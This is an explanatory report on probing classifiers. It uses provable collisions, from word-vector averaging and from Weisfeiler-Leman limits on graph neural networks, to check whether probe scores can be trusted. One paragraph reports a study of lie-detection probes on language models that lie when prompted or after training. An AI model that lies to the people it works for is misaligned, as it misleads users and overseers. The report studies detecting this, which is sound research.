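# Using provable limits on what a network can represent to check probes

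## What a probe measures, and what it means for a network to be unable to hold a feature

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence, a picture or a molecule, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, from the output of the layer before, and the last layer produces an answer. The vector at a given layer is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. It may have thousands of entries, and nobody can tell what information they carry by looking at them.

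A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from these vectors, such as a word's part of speech or the number of rings in a molecule. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two studies of word vectors from 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed it for image networks and compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many points at once.

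Researchers have argued for years over whether a probe's high score shows that the network has learned the property being probed, partly because they seldom know the right answer independently of the probe. But some networks provably give two different inputs the same vector, however anyone trains them, so no probe can tell those inputs apart. In such cases, researchers can prove part of the answer in advance and check the probe's score against it.

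### Training a probe and reading its score

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of an English-French translation network carries information about the language of the input. The researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the layer's vector for each one, and labels each vector "English" or "French". The probe starts by guessing the labels, and training adjusts its weights after each error. The network's weights stay frozen, so training the probe can't change the vectors. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

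If f(x) is the representation of an input x and g is the probe, the probe's prediction is g(f(x)). A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each entry of the vector f(x) by a learned weight, adds up the results, and bases its prediction on the total. For a yes-or-no property, this draws one flat boundary through the space of vectors. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can draw curved and broken boundaries. It can therefore detect, for instance, a property that holds when exactly one of two entries is large, which no flat boundary captures. Researchers still don't agree on which kind to prefer, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes before reporting results for both.

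A probe for a categorical property is usually scored by accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy means little by itself. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. If nine sentences in ten are English, it is low, because always predicting "English", without using the vectors, scores 90. *Decoding* a property therefore means predicting it from representations better than some stated baseline.

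For properties that come as numbers, such as a count of rings, researchers mostly report R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data. R² depends on the dataset as well as the probe, because its denominator is the variance of the true values. A probe that is always off by exactly one ring scores 0.96 when the variance of the true counts is 25, and 0 when it is 1.

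### Present, computed, used

People may cite a high probe score to support any of three claims about a network: that the information is *present* in the representation, that the network *computed* it, or that the network *uses* it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs quite different evidence.

A score most directly supports a claim of presence. If a probe beats its baseline on fresh inputs, then something in the vectors varies with the property, though it may not be the property itself. Yetman discusses an experiment in which the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the internal vectors of LLaMA, a language model. The probes did well, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, for some probes to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found a feature that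 correlated with truth in the training sets but not outside them. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows information about truth in the vectors, if only indirectly. That seems right, but it is a much weaker finding than the scores first suggested.

Finding a feature with a probe also doesn't show how important that feature is to the representation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that in wav2vec2-base, a network for processing speech, a probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores show that both kinds of information are available, but not how much of the vector each accounts for, so they don't establish that speaker identity does more to shape the representation.

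It is harder to show that the network computed the property, because the probe may have computed it instead. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which one person's success in following the clues does not show that another could follow them, since the first may be cleverer. Likewise, a powerful probe may compute a property that no layer of the network computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a property as computable from the representation but not encoded in it. Sometimes a probe needs very little learned computation to succeed. Alain and Bengio inserted probes into an untrained network for reading handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

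A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Researchers train the network and the probe on different tasks, and the probe's score doesn't depend on what later layers do with the vector. The information may be left over from earlier processing. To show use, a researcher has to remove or alter the part of the vector that the probe relies on, run the rest of the network, and see whether its output changes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that relations between a concept and its parent category are linearly decodable in all four models it tests, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carry the relation often have only weak control over the words the model predicts.

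(Philosophers sometimes build all of this into the word "representation". For Yetman an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system can exploit that information, and if the state plays a mechanistic role in robust behaviour related to the feature. In machine learning the word just means the vector.)

The distinction matters when people want to act on a probe's output, as in lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities on language models that lie. When a prompt told the models to lie, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so that guessing gives 0.5) was between 0.81 and 0.85. When the models had learned to lie through training, it was between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector that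 responds to something merely correlated with lying may still help an auditor who has other tools. However, such a detector cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes. Barez and colleagues go further and list evaluating safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probing.

### Two inputs, one vector

These difficulties all concern how to interpret a probe's success. A failure is no easier to interpret, because a probe may fail from too little data or capacity even when a better probe would succeed. No number of failed probes can therefore prove that a representation lacks a property, though a mathematical argument sometimes can.

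The lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 both have an average of 2, so no computation on the average can recover the order.

The general version is just as short. Let x and x′ be two different inputs, and suppose that f(x) = f(x′) for every setting of the network's weights. Call this a *collision*. Then for every probe g,

g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)).

The statement holds because g is a function, and a function always returns the same output for the same input. The size of the probe, the amount of training data and the training method make no difference. Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara (2026), in *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, make the same point about networks that process graphs, writing that two inputs with the same vector are "indistinguishable to every predictor built on it".

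A collision in the sense above must hold for every setting of the weights. It is therefore a property of the architecture, and a researcher can prove it before training anything. If one trained network merges two inputs, that doesn't prove a collision, because the same architecture might keep them apart after a different training run.

Two inputs x and x′ form a *twin pair* for a property if they collide but differ in that property. Any probe must give both the same answer, so on a yes-or-no property it gets at most one of them right. The twin pairs in a dataset therefore set a score ceiling, the best score any probe can reach on that dataset. In this report, an architecture cannot hold a property if at least one twin pair exists for that property.

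If a network is unable to hold a feature, its representation fails to determine the property for some inputs, but it may still help predict the property for others. For example, averaging cannot hold the property "this list is in ascending order", because 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 have the same average. But in a collection of lists with no such pairs, the average might be a decent guide to whether a list is in ascending order.

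### Lost information and missing computation

A network can also keep all the information that determines a property and still be unable to compute it. For example, a network might pass a 200-digit number through its layers unchanged but be unable to find its prime factors. This limit on computation is different from a collision, which is a limit on information. Once two inputs collide, no later computation can recover the difference between them.

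Classical information theory covers only the second kind of limit. Its central quantity, mutual information I(X;Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). So a layer can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes did better on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes for the image's category fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they measured. They explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw code. The code contains all the information a person on the savannah would need to recognize the lion, but nobody could read it in time.

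Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this thought into a definition. An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decipher it, but it is of no use to a reader who cannot break the cipher. So they fix a family V of predictors that the reader is able to run. They measure how badly the best member of V does at predicting Y without seeing X, subtract how badly the best member does after seeing X, and call the difference the V-information from X to Y:

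I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H_V is the lowest average penalty that a member of V can achieve, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, V-information is the best achievable R² multiplied by the variance of Y. The R² of a well-fitted linear probe therefore measures the information that a linear predictor can use. Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow as data passes through a network, because the network can convert information into a form that the predictors in V can use.

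For large language models, the distinction between whether information is present and how hard it is to extract determines which limits are possible. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that if no two sentences share a representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentences do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that in standard text-generating transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors. Where that holds, the vectors retain all the information the text contains about any of its properties, so limits can only concern how hard that information is to extract.

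A surprising probe score means different things under the two limits. If theory shows that a network cannot compute a property but a probe decodes it anyway, the results don't conflict, since the probe may have computed the property itself. In a collision, the network gives both inputs of a twin pair the same representation, so no probe can tell them apart, however much it computes.

### A score that should not be there

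Suppose an architecture has twin pairs for some property, but a probe on its representations scores well above the baseline for that property. Suppose also that the theorem is correct and the score was calculated correctly. There are three more ordinary explanations to rule out before considering whether the trained network exceeds the theorem's limits or whether the theorem has no bearing on practice. Neither of those conclusions follows from the score.

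A *leak* is information that reaches the probe by a route the theorem assumes does not exist. For example, if each number in a list arrives with its position attached, even an average can carry traces of the order. A *correlate* is a feature that the network can hold and that happens to predict the property on the dataset in use. The average would be a correlate of ascending order if the ascending lists in the dataset tended to contain larger numbers. *Probe overreach* is the error of crediting the network with what the probe itself memorised or computed. Control tasks, which give the probe random labels to learn, are meant to expose this error.

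Of these, only a leak can let a probe distinguish the two members of a twin pair. A probe that relies on a correlate or on memorization gets its score from the rest of the dataset and still gives both members of every twin pair the same output.

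## 2016 to 2018: word order decoded from vectors that cannot contain it

A simple way to turn a sentence into a vector is to average the vectors of its words. Programs such as word2vec learn these word vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Averaging takes little compute and works surprisingly well, and researchers still use plain word vectors as a baseline when they probe today's language models.

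The average of a sentence's word vectors doesn't depend on word order. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so they have the same average, whatever the word vectors are. Any two orderings of the same words therefore collide, and these two sentences form a twin pair for the question of whether "dog" comes before "cat". *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) reports a probe trained on averaged vectors to predict which of two words came first. Yet the probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

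### The word-order experiment

Adi and colleagues compared ways of turning sentences into vectors by probing for three basic properties: a sentence's length, the words in it, and their order. They trained two kinds of encoder on a million Wikipedia sentences. One averaged word2vec vectors, and the other was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its vector at each step, so word order can affect the result. They trained the LSTM to reproduce each sentence from its final vector.

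The word-order probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, trained on 150,000 of the Wikipedia sentences and tested on another 25,000. It received three vectors: one for the sentence and one for each of two words picked at random from it. It had to predict whether the first word of the pair came before the second in the sentence. Each sentence supplied two examples, one with the pair in its true order and one with the pair flipped, so exactly half of the correct answers were "before".

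The sentence vector is useless by itself because flipping gives two examples with the same sentence vector but opposite answers. However, the probe also receives the two word vectors separately from the average, and these are informative because some English words tend to come before others. For example, "he" comes before "was" more often than after it. A probe can learn many such regularities from 300,000 labelled pairs and apply them without using the sentence vector.

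The LSTM's vectors did much better, with an accuracy of 91% at the largest size. But the 70% was the stranger result.

The 70% score doesn't contradict the mathematics, though. A sample of Wikipedia contains hardly any twin pairs, so the highest possible score on this dataset was close to 100%.

### Two tests of where the score came from

Adi and colleagues first trained and tested the probe on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector. Accuracy fell by about 3 points for the averaging encoder and by far more for the LSTM. Nearly all of the averaging encoder's apparent success had therefore come from the word pair.

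The other 3 points did come from the sentence vector. Averaging discards word order, but the average still keeps a good record of which words a sentence contains. *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings* (Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues) reports that earlier work by Arora and colleagues had recovered a sentence's words from its average almost perfectly. The other words in a sentence can change the likely order of a given pair. If a sentence also contains "why" and a question mark, for example, "was" becomes more likely to come before "he". Adi and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind.

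Some simple probability shows how far such regularities can take a probe. Consider all the sentences made up of a given collection of words, and let p be the share of them in which the first word of the pair comes before the second. The best any probe can do with an averaged vector is to choose the more common order every time. Its accuracy is then

best accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p) over the dataset.

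If p is 0.7 for every pair, the probe can score 70% without any information about the word order of the particular sentence.

For their second test, Adi and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of every sentence and repeated the experiment with the same encoders. After shuffling, either order of any pair is equally likely, so p is 0.5 throughout, and so is the best possible accuracy from the averaged vectors. Shuffling removes the correlate but leaves the averaged vectors unchanged, because each sentence still has the same words. Order accuracy on the averaged vectors fell to chance, while the probes for length and word content did as well as before. The LSTM's order score dropped only slightly.

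That slight drop is harder to interpret than the averaging encoder's collapse. Shuffling removes the correlate but also changes an LSTM's vectors, and either effect could have lowered the score. The problem is larger for skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it is given. Its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 76.5% on word order and from 82.1% to 68.2% on length, even though shuffling doesn't change a sentence's length. Adi and colleagues concluded that skip-thought depends on natural word order when it encodes a sentence.

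Despite these tests, the paper still concludes that averaged vectors can be used to reconstruct "a non-trivial amount of the original word order". This overstates the result, because the probe was guessing the likely order from the words themselves and could not recover the order when the words no longer predicted it.

### Sentence length and the limits of intuition

Probes also recovered some information about a sentence's length from the averaged vectors. Averaging seems to discard length, since it divides the sum of the word vectors by the number of words, and Adi and colleagues did not expect the averages to encode it at all. They sorted sentences into eight length ranges, the most common of which made up 20.1% of the test set. Probes picked the right range 45% to 65% of the time from the averaged vectors, depending on the vectors' size, and 82% to 87% of the time from the LSTM's vectors.

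Adi and colleagues explained this by the vector's *norm*, its distance from zero, which shrinks as sentences grow. Suppose that the entries of the word vectors behave like independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Positive and negative entries partly cancel in an average, and they cancel more completely the more words there are. For n words and vectors with d entries,

expected squared norm of the average = dσ²/n.

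Under this model, the vector for a 45-word sentence has about a third the norm of the vector for a 5-word sentence. Real word vectors aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide.

But the norm may not be the main source of the information. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) probed for sentence length in averages of GloVe vectors, another standard set of word vectors. The intact vectors scored 0.948, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Giving each vector a random norm but keeping its direction lowered the score only to 0.938. Keeping the norm and randomising the direction lowered it to 0.548. So most of the length information in these vectors was in their direction. Perhaps long sentences contain a more uniform mix of common words, which would make their averages point in similar directions. The 0.548 may understate how much length information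 the norm contains, since a small probe might not be able to compute a norm accurately from 300 random-looking entries.

Either way, the expectation that averaging would erase length was wrong, and it is worth seeing exactly where it went wrong. The average can be written as

average = sum over words w of (share of the sentence made up by w) × (vector for w).

Two sentences therefore have the same average for every choice of word vectors exactly when each word makes up the same share of both. All reorderings of a sentence meet this condition. Sentences of different lengths meet it only in unusual cases, such as "very good" and "very good very good". These are twin pairs for length, so by the strict definition averaging cannot hold length. But Wikipedia has very few such pairs, and for ordinary sentences you can infer a good deal about length from the shares. For example, if "the" makes up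 two sevenths of a sentence, the number of words must be a multiple of seven.

Before treating a probe's score as suspicious, a researcher needs to know which inputs the network gives the same representation and how many of them the dataset contains. An intuition that the network discards some property does not prove that it does, and even a correct proof may apply to only a few unusual inputs.

### Turning the limit into a check on the dataset

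Shuffled sentences are no longer English, so they are a poor test of whether an encoder captures meaning. Another way to remove the correlate is to write sentences whose words don't give away the answer. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) uses such sentences to test whether vectors encode who did what to whom. Its examples include pairs such as "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor". In a small experiment, every sentence contained the word "school", and the probe had to decide whether the school performed the action or underwent it. Two kinds of averaged vectors scored 48.0% and 48.6%, while skip-thought scored 91.2%. All three scored 100% when the probe only had to detect whether "school" was present.

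In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) used the averaging encoder's inability to represent word order as a routine check on datasets. They argued that the 70% in the earlier Wikipedia experiment must reflect general regularities of word order, because an average cannot hold the order of a particular sentence. So if an average beats chance on a task that requires word order, the dataset is flawed and its makers should fix it. They also wrote a program that generated thousands of controlled sentences from a small vocabulary, in varied grammatical forms.

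On these sentences the averages scored 51.3% on who performed an action and 50.9% on which of two verbs was negated. On word order they scored 55.0%, while four encoders that process words in sequence scored between 86.4% and 93.2%. With 1,000 test items, guessing would rarely score above 53%, so the 55.0% probably reflects a real flaw. Ettinger and colleagues also thought so, and attributed it to always asking about one noun and one verb. When they replaced either the sentence vector or the word inputs with random vectors, the probe scored at chance, so the flaw must have come from some combination of the two.

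This check catches only correlates that an average of word vectors can represent. An order-sensitive encoder may still succeed through a shortcut that depends on word order. On the negation task, three of the four sequential encoders scored above 96%, and Ettinger and colleagues suspected that they were simply linking "not" to the next verb. The averages' near-chance score rules out an answer based on vocabulary alone, but not this shortcut.

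A score at chance also means different things for different encoders. Averaged word vectors can't show who performed the action, because two sentences with the same words in a different order get the same average. InferSent, which is built on an LSTM, scored 50.1% on this task, but it doesn't have this limit, so a different probe might have found the information.

### What a bag of words reveals about grammar

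In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) objected that giving the probe separate word vectors was "polluting" a test of sentence vectors. They designed ten tasks in which the probe's only input was the sentence vector. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all taken from books. For the eight tasks that concern grammar or meaning, the table compares averaged word vectors with an LSTM trained to translate English into French.

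| What the probe must predict | Guessing (%) | Averaged word vectors (%) | Translation LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 73.7 |
| Whether two clauses were swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| Whether a noun or verb was replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.2 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree (8 classes) | 17.9 | 37.1 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases (20 classes) | 5.0 | 68.1 | 81.9 |
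| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.1 |

Swapping two neighbouring words doesn't change the average, and the score of 50.8% is about what guessing would give. (The LSTM scored 70.6% on this task even with random weights, so little of its advantage comes from training.) Replacing a word does change the average, so no collision prevents a probe from doing the third task.

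The averages scored 54.8% on swapped clauses, and with 10,000 test sentences, guessing would almost never land that far from 50%, though Conneau and colleagues describe the averages as performing randomly on all three of these tasks. Klubička and Kelleher found a similar small excess on the same dataset with GloVe vectors, scoring 0.549 where guessing gets 0.5. If the clauses were swapped in a random half of the sentences and the words stayed the same, an average should have scored at chance. The most likely explanation is a small leak in the data, and capital letters could be the source. A sentence that begins with "They" and later has "I" may contain "they" instead once its clauses are swapped. If "They" and "they" have different vectors, the average depends slightly on which clause came first.

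The high scores in the lower half of the table come instead from the redundancy of natural language, which Conneau and colleagues point out. A probe can often get the tense or number right without using grammar to find the main verb, subject or object. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. The corresponding figures for the number of the subject and of the object were 75.9% and 78.7%. Word vectors carry tense and number, so their average follows the majority, which is usually right. The probe couldn't have memorised the target words in the test set, because Conneau and colleagues kept them out of the training set.

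Majority voting can't fully explain these results, because a probe that always followed the majority would get only 75.9% on subject number, and the averages scored 82.1%. Verb agreement may explain some of the difference, since "was" and "were" often indicate the subject's number even if the probe can't identify the subject. For the top-level phrases, Conneau and colleagues conjecture that the average reflects parts of speech. A question beginning with a phrase like "how long" must contain a question word and will often contain an auxiliary verb, and both affect the average wherever they appear in the sentence.

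On tense, the translation LSTM scored 89.5%, only 0.4 points above what the average of the word vectors scored. Without that comparison, the LSTM's score would look like good evidence of grammatical analysis.

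## 2018 to 2020: the theorems on which graphs a network cannot tell apart

It is easy to see which sentences averaging cannot tell apart. It is much harder to find the inputs that a network with several trained layers cannot tell apart, because they depend on everything those layers could learn to compute. Researchers have worked this out for one large family of networks, those that process graphs.

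A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In October 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues) proved nearly the same theorem about the most common kind of graph network. Such a network gives two graphs the same vector whenever the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a simple procedure from 1968, fails to separate them. The test needs no network or training, so a researcher can use it to find collisions in advance.

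### Message passing

In a message-passing network, each node starts with a vector of input features, such as the chemical element of an atom. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same value. Each layer then updates every node v in two steps:

a(v) = AGGREGATE(vectors of v's neighbours)

new h(v) = COMBINE(old h(v), a(v))

AGGREGATE might be a sum, a mean or a maximum, and COMBINE is often a small neural network. Every node in a layer uses the same two functions. After the last layer, a *readout*, such as a sum over all nodes, produces one vector for the whole graph.

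The nodes of a graph have no natural order, so a chemist can number the atoms of a molecule in any way without changing the molecule. AGGREGATE and the readout therefore take a *multiset* as input, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats do, so {a, a, b} differs from {a, b}. Averaged word vectors lose word order for the same reason, but in a graph network the loss happens at every node in every layer.

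After one layer, a node's vector can reflect its neighbours, and after two layers, its neighbours' neighbours. But messages don't identify the node they came from. In a triangle, information that leaves a node can travel round it and return three layers later, unmarked as the node's own.

### The 1-WL test

Two graphs are *isomorphic* if they are the same graph with the nodes numbered differently. The one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL test, tries to show that two graphs are not isomorphic. It runs on both graphs at once, using colours as labels:

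1. Colour each node according to its features. If there are no features, use one colour for all the nodes.
2. For each node, write down its colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Recolour the nodes so that two nodes share a new colour exactly when their entries from step 2 are the same.
4. Count the nodes of each colour in each graph. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If they match, go back to step 2, and stop once a round creates no new distinctions.

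Four nodes joined in a row and a star, in which one central node is joined to three others, both have four nodes and three edges. After one round, the row has two nodes with the "one neighbour" colour and two with the "two neighbours" colour. The star has three nodes with the "one neighbour" colour and none with the "two neighbours" colour, so the test has told the graphs apart.

If the counts still match at the end, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic. Morris and colleagues note that the procedure never needs more rounds than the larger graph has nodes.

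### Why a network can't do better than the test

By the theorem, if two nodes have the same colour after t rounds of the test, a message-passing network gives them the same vector after t layers. This holds for any weights and any choice of AGGREGATE and COMBINE, provided that nodes with the same starting colour start with the same vector, all nodes share the same functions, and AGGREGATE depends only on the multiset of neighbours' vectors.

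The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the claim is true by assumption. Now suppose it is true after t layers, and take two nodes u and v that have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the recolouring rule, u and v already had the same colour after t rounds, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. Since the claim holds after t layers, u and v had the same vector after t layers, and their neighbours had the same multiset of vectors. So AGGREGATE and COMBINE each have the same input at both nodes and give the same output, and u and v have the same vector after t + 1 layers.

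The result for whole graphs follows directly. If two graphs have the same colour counts, their nodes have the same multiset of vectors, so any readout that ignores order gives the same result for both. Two non-isomorphic graphs that 1-WL cannot separate are therefore a collision.

Xu and colleagues also proved a converse. If AGGREGATE, COMBINE and the readout are *injective*, meaning that they never give the same output for two different inputs, then a network with enough layers separates every pair of graphs that the test separates. The proof is a similar induction. Nodes with different colours start with different vectors, and injective functions keep those vectors different. The result assumes that the input features come from a countable set, such as the chemical elements, rather than a continuous range.

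A sum can be injective if the colours are suitably encoded first. The encoding is needed because different numbers can have the same sum, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do. If every node has fewer than ten neighbours, the first colour can be encoded as 0.1, the second as 0.01 and the third as 0.001. A sum of 0.21 can then only come from two neighbours of the first colour and one of the second. Xu and colleagues designed the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which sums its neighbours' vectors and has enough capacity to learn a code of this kind.

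Means and maxima are not injective. The mean is the same for {a, b} and {a, a, b, b}, and the maximum does not depend on how often a value repeats, so networks that use them have more collisions than the test. If every node starts with the same value, taking the mean of the neighbours leaves all the nodes equal in every graph. Xu and colleagues tried this on graphs of Reddit discussions, where nodes are users, edges are replies, and all nodes start with the same feature. Networks based on means scored 50.0% on a task with two balanced classes and 20.0% on one with five, the same as guessing. GIN scored 92.4% and 57.5% on these tasks.

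The theorem covers all weights, while its converse only shows that suitable weights exist. For an architecture like GIN, the collisions are therefore exactly the pairs of graphs that 1-WL does not separate, but a particular trained network may also merge other graphs.

### A ring and two triangles

The standard example compares a ring of six nodes with two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours.

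Every node starts with the value 1, and each layer replaces a node's value with that value plus the sum of its neighbours' values. The first layer takes every node from 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the second takes it from 3 to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The readout adds up the values of the six nodes, which gives 54 for both the ring and the triangles.

A network with millions of weights would compute something more complicated than 3 and 9, but it would still compute the same thing at all twelve nodes, because each one has the same value as both of its neighbours. In the 1-WL test, likewise, all the nodes keep a single colour in every round. Yet the graphs are quite different:

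| Property | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components (separate pieces) | 1 | 2 |
| Triangles | 0 | 2 |
| Cycles of any length | 1 | 2 |
| Girth (length of the shortest cycle) | 6 | 3 |
| Circumference (length of the longest cycle) | 6 | 3 |
| Greatest distance within a component | 3 | 1 |

The two graphs are a twin pair for every property in the table.

The same argument applies to any two featureless graphs with the same number of nodes if every node in both graphs has the same number of neighbours. Adding node features doesn't always let the network tell such graphs apart. In *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020) label the nodes of the ring and the triangles B, C or D. Each triangle has one node of each kind, and the ring runs B, C, D, B, C, D. In both graphs, every node has one neighbour of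 each of the other two kinds, so the network still can't distinguish the graphs.

Nodes within a single graph can also be indistinguishable. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node ring. All seven nodes get the same colour, so a probe on node vectors can't identify which ones belong to the triangle.

### Which properties a network cannot hold

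Garg and colleagues say that a network *decides* a property if it gives different outputs for any two graphs that differ in that property. A single twin pair that differs in the property rules this out, so a network that cannot hold a property cannot decide it. They proved that message-passing networks with a readout that ignores node order cannot decide girth, circumference, diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes), radius, the total number of cycles, whether two cycles share an edge, or whether the graph contains k nodes all joined to one another, for k of 3 or more. For most of these properties, their twin pair is an eight-node ring and a graph made of two four-node rings.

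They also looked at two stronger designs. In the first, each node numbers its own edges, so the network can treat the node's neighbours differently. Whether such a network can separate the ring from the triangles depends on the numbering. For every property listed above, some numbering leaves the network unable to decide it. The second design, DimeNet, is a network for molecules that also uses the distances and angles between atoms. It can't decide girth, circumference, diameter, radius or the total number of cycles either.

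In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) asked which small patterns a network can count. The answer depends on whether the pattern is counted as a *subgraph*, which is any selection of a graph's nodes and edges, or as an *induced subgraph*, which is a selection of nodes with every edge between them. As a subgraph, the pattern of three nodes in a row occurs six times in the ring and six times in the two triangles, since every node is the middle of one such row. As an induced subgraph, it occurs six times in the ring but never in the triangles, where the two end nodes are also joined.

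Chen and colleagues proved that message-passing networks cannot count the induced occurrences of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. These networks can count the subgraph occurrences of stars, in which one central node is joined to all the others. For example, three nodes in a row form a star, and a node with d neighbours is the centre of d(d − 1)/2 such stars, so a network can count them by computing d at each node and summing d(d − 1)/2 over all nodes. For graphs without features, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Arvind and others showing that stars and pairs of separate edges are the only patterns that 1-WL can count as subgraphs.

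Their proof of the negative result shows how to make twin pairs. Both graphs start with two copies of the pattern, and in each copy A and B are the same two nodes that the pattern doesn't join. In the first graph, an edge joins A to B within each copy, which destroys the pattern. In the second, an edge joins each copy's A to the other copy's B, which leaves both copies of the pattern intact. Each A and B gains one neighbour of the same kind either way, so 1-WL can't tell the graphs apart. If the pattern is three nodes in a row, the first graph is two triangles and the second is a six-node ring.

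As with averaged vectors and word order, a probe may still predict these properties on ordinary data from features that correlate with them. For example, graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles, and a message-passing network can count edges.

### Ways past the limit

Researchers have found several ways to break the theorem's assumptions. Each could leak a "forbidden" property into the network, so an auditor who sees a probe decode such a property needs to check for them first.

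Giving each node a unique number as an identifier lets a network trace messages back to their source. For example, if node 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, and node 2 has neighbours 1 and 3, the three form a triangle. However, the output may change when someone renumbers the nodes.

Giving each node a unique identifier lets a network tell such graphs apart, but there are still limits on what it can compute. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, showed that to compute the diameter of some graphs with n nodes, a network with vectors of width w needs a number of layers that grows at least as fast as n/(w log n). Distances in these graphs stay short as n grows, so the difficulty seems to be how much information narrow vectors can carry rather than how far it has to travel.

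Giving each node a random number as a feature works much like giving it an identifier. But fresh random numbers give the same graph a different vector on every run, so different vectors for the ring and the triangles don't show that the network encodes the number of components. The network still has to learn which differences between vectors matter.

A random walk moves at each step to a neighbour chosen at random. A random-walk encoding gives each node the probability that a walk starting there is back after two steps, after three steps and so on. A three-step walk in either graph has eight equally likely routes. In a triangle, two of them end where they began, one in each direction, so the probability of return is 1/4. In the six-node ring it is 0, because a walk can only return after an even number of steps. Nodes in the two graphs therefore start with different features, and the network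 can tell the graphs apart. An encoding that stopped at two steps would not be enough, because the probability of return after two steps is 1/2 in both graphs.

Distinguishing longer rings requires longer random walks. Jahin and colleagues compare one long ring with several four-node rings. The return probabilities first differ at four steps, when they are 3/8 on the long ring and 1/2 on the four-node rings. They also found two non-isomorphic graphs that have the same encoding even when it includes every even walk length up to 16.

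**Laplacian encodings.** The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. It has one zero eigenvalue for every connected component. The ring's eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, and those of the two triangles are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. In practice, each node usually gets its entries from some of the eigenvectors. These entries are partly arbitrary, since an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

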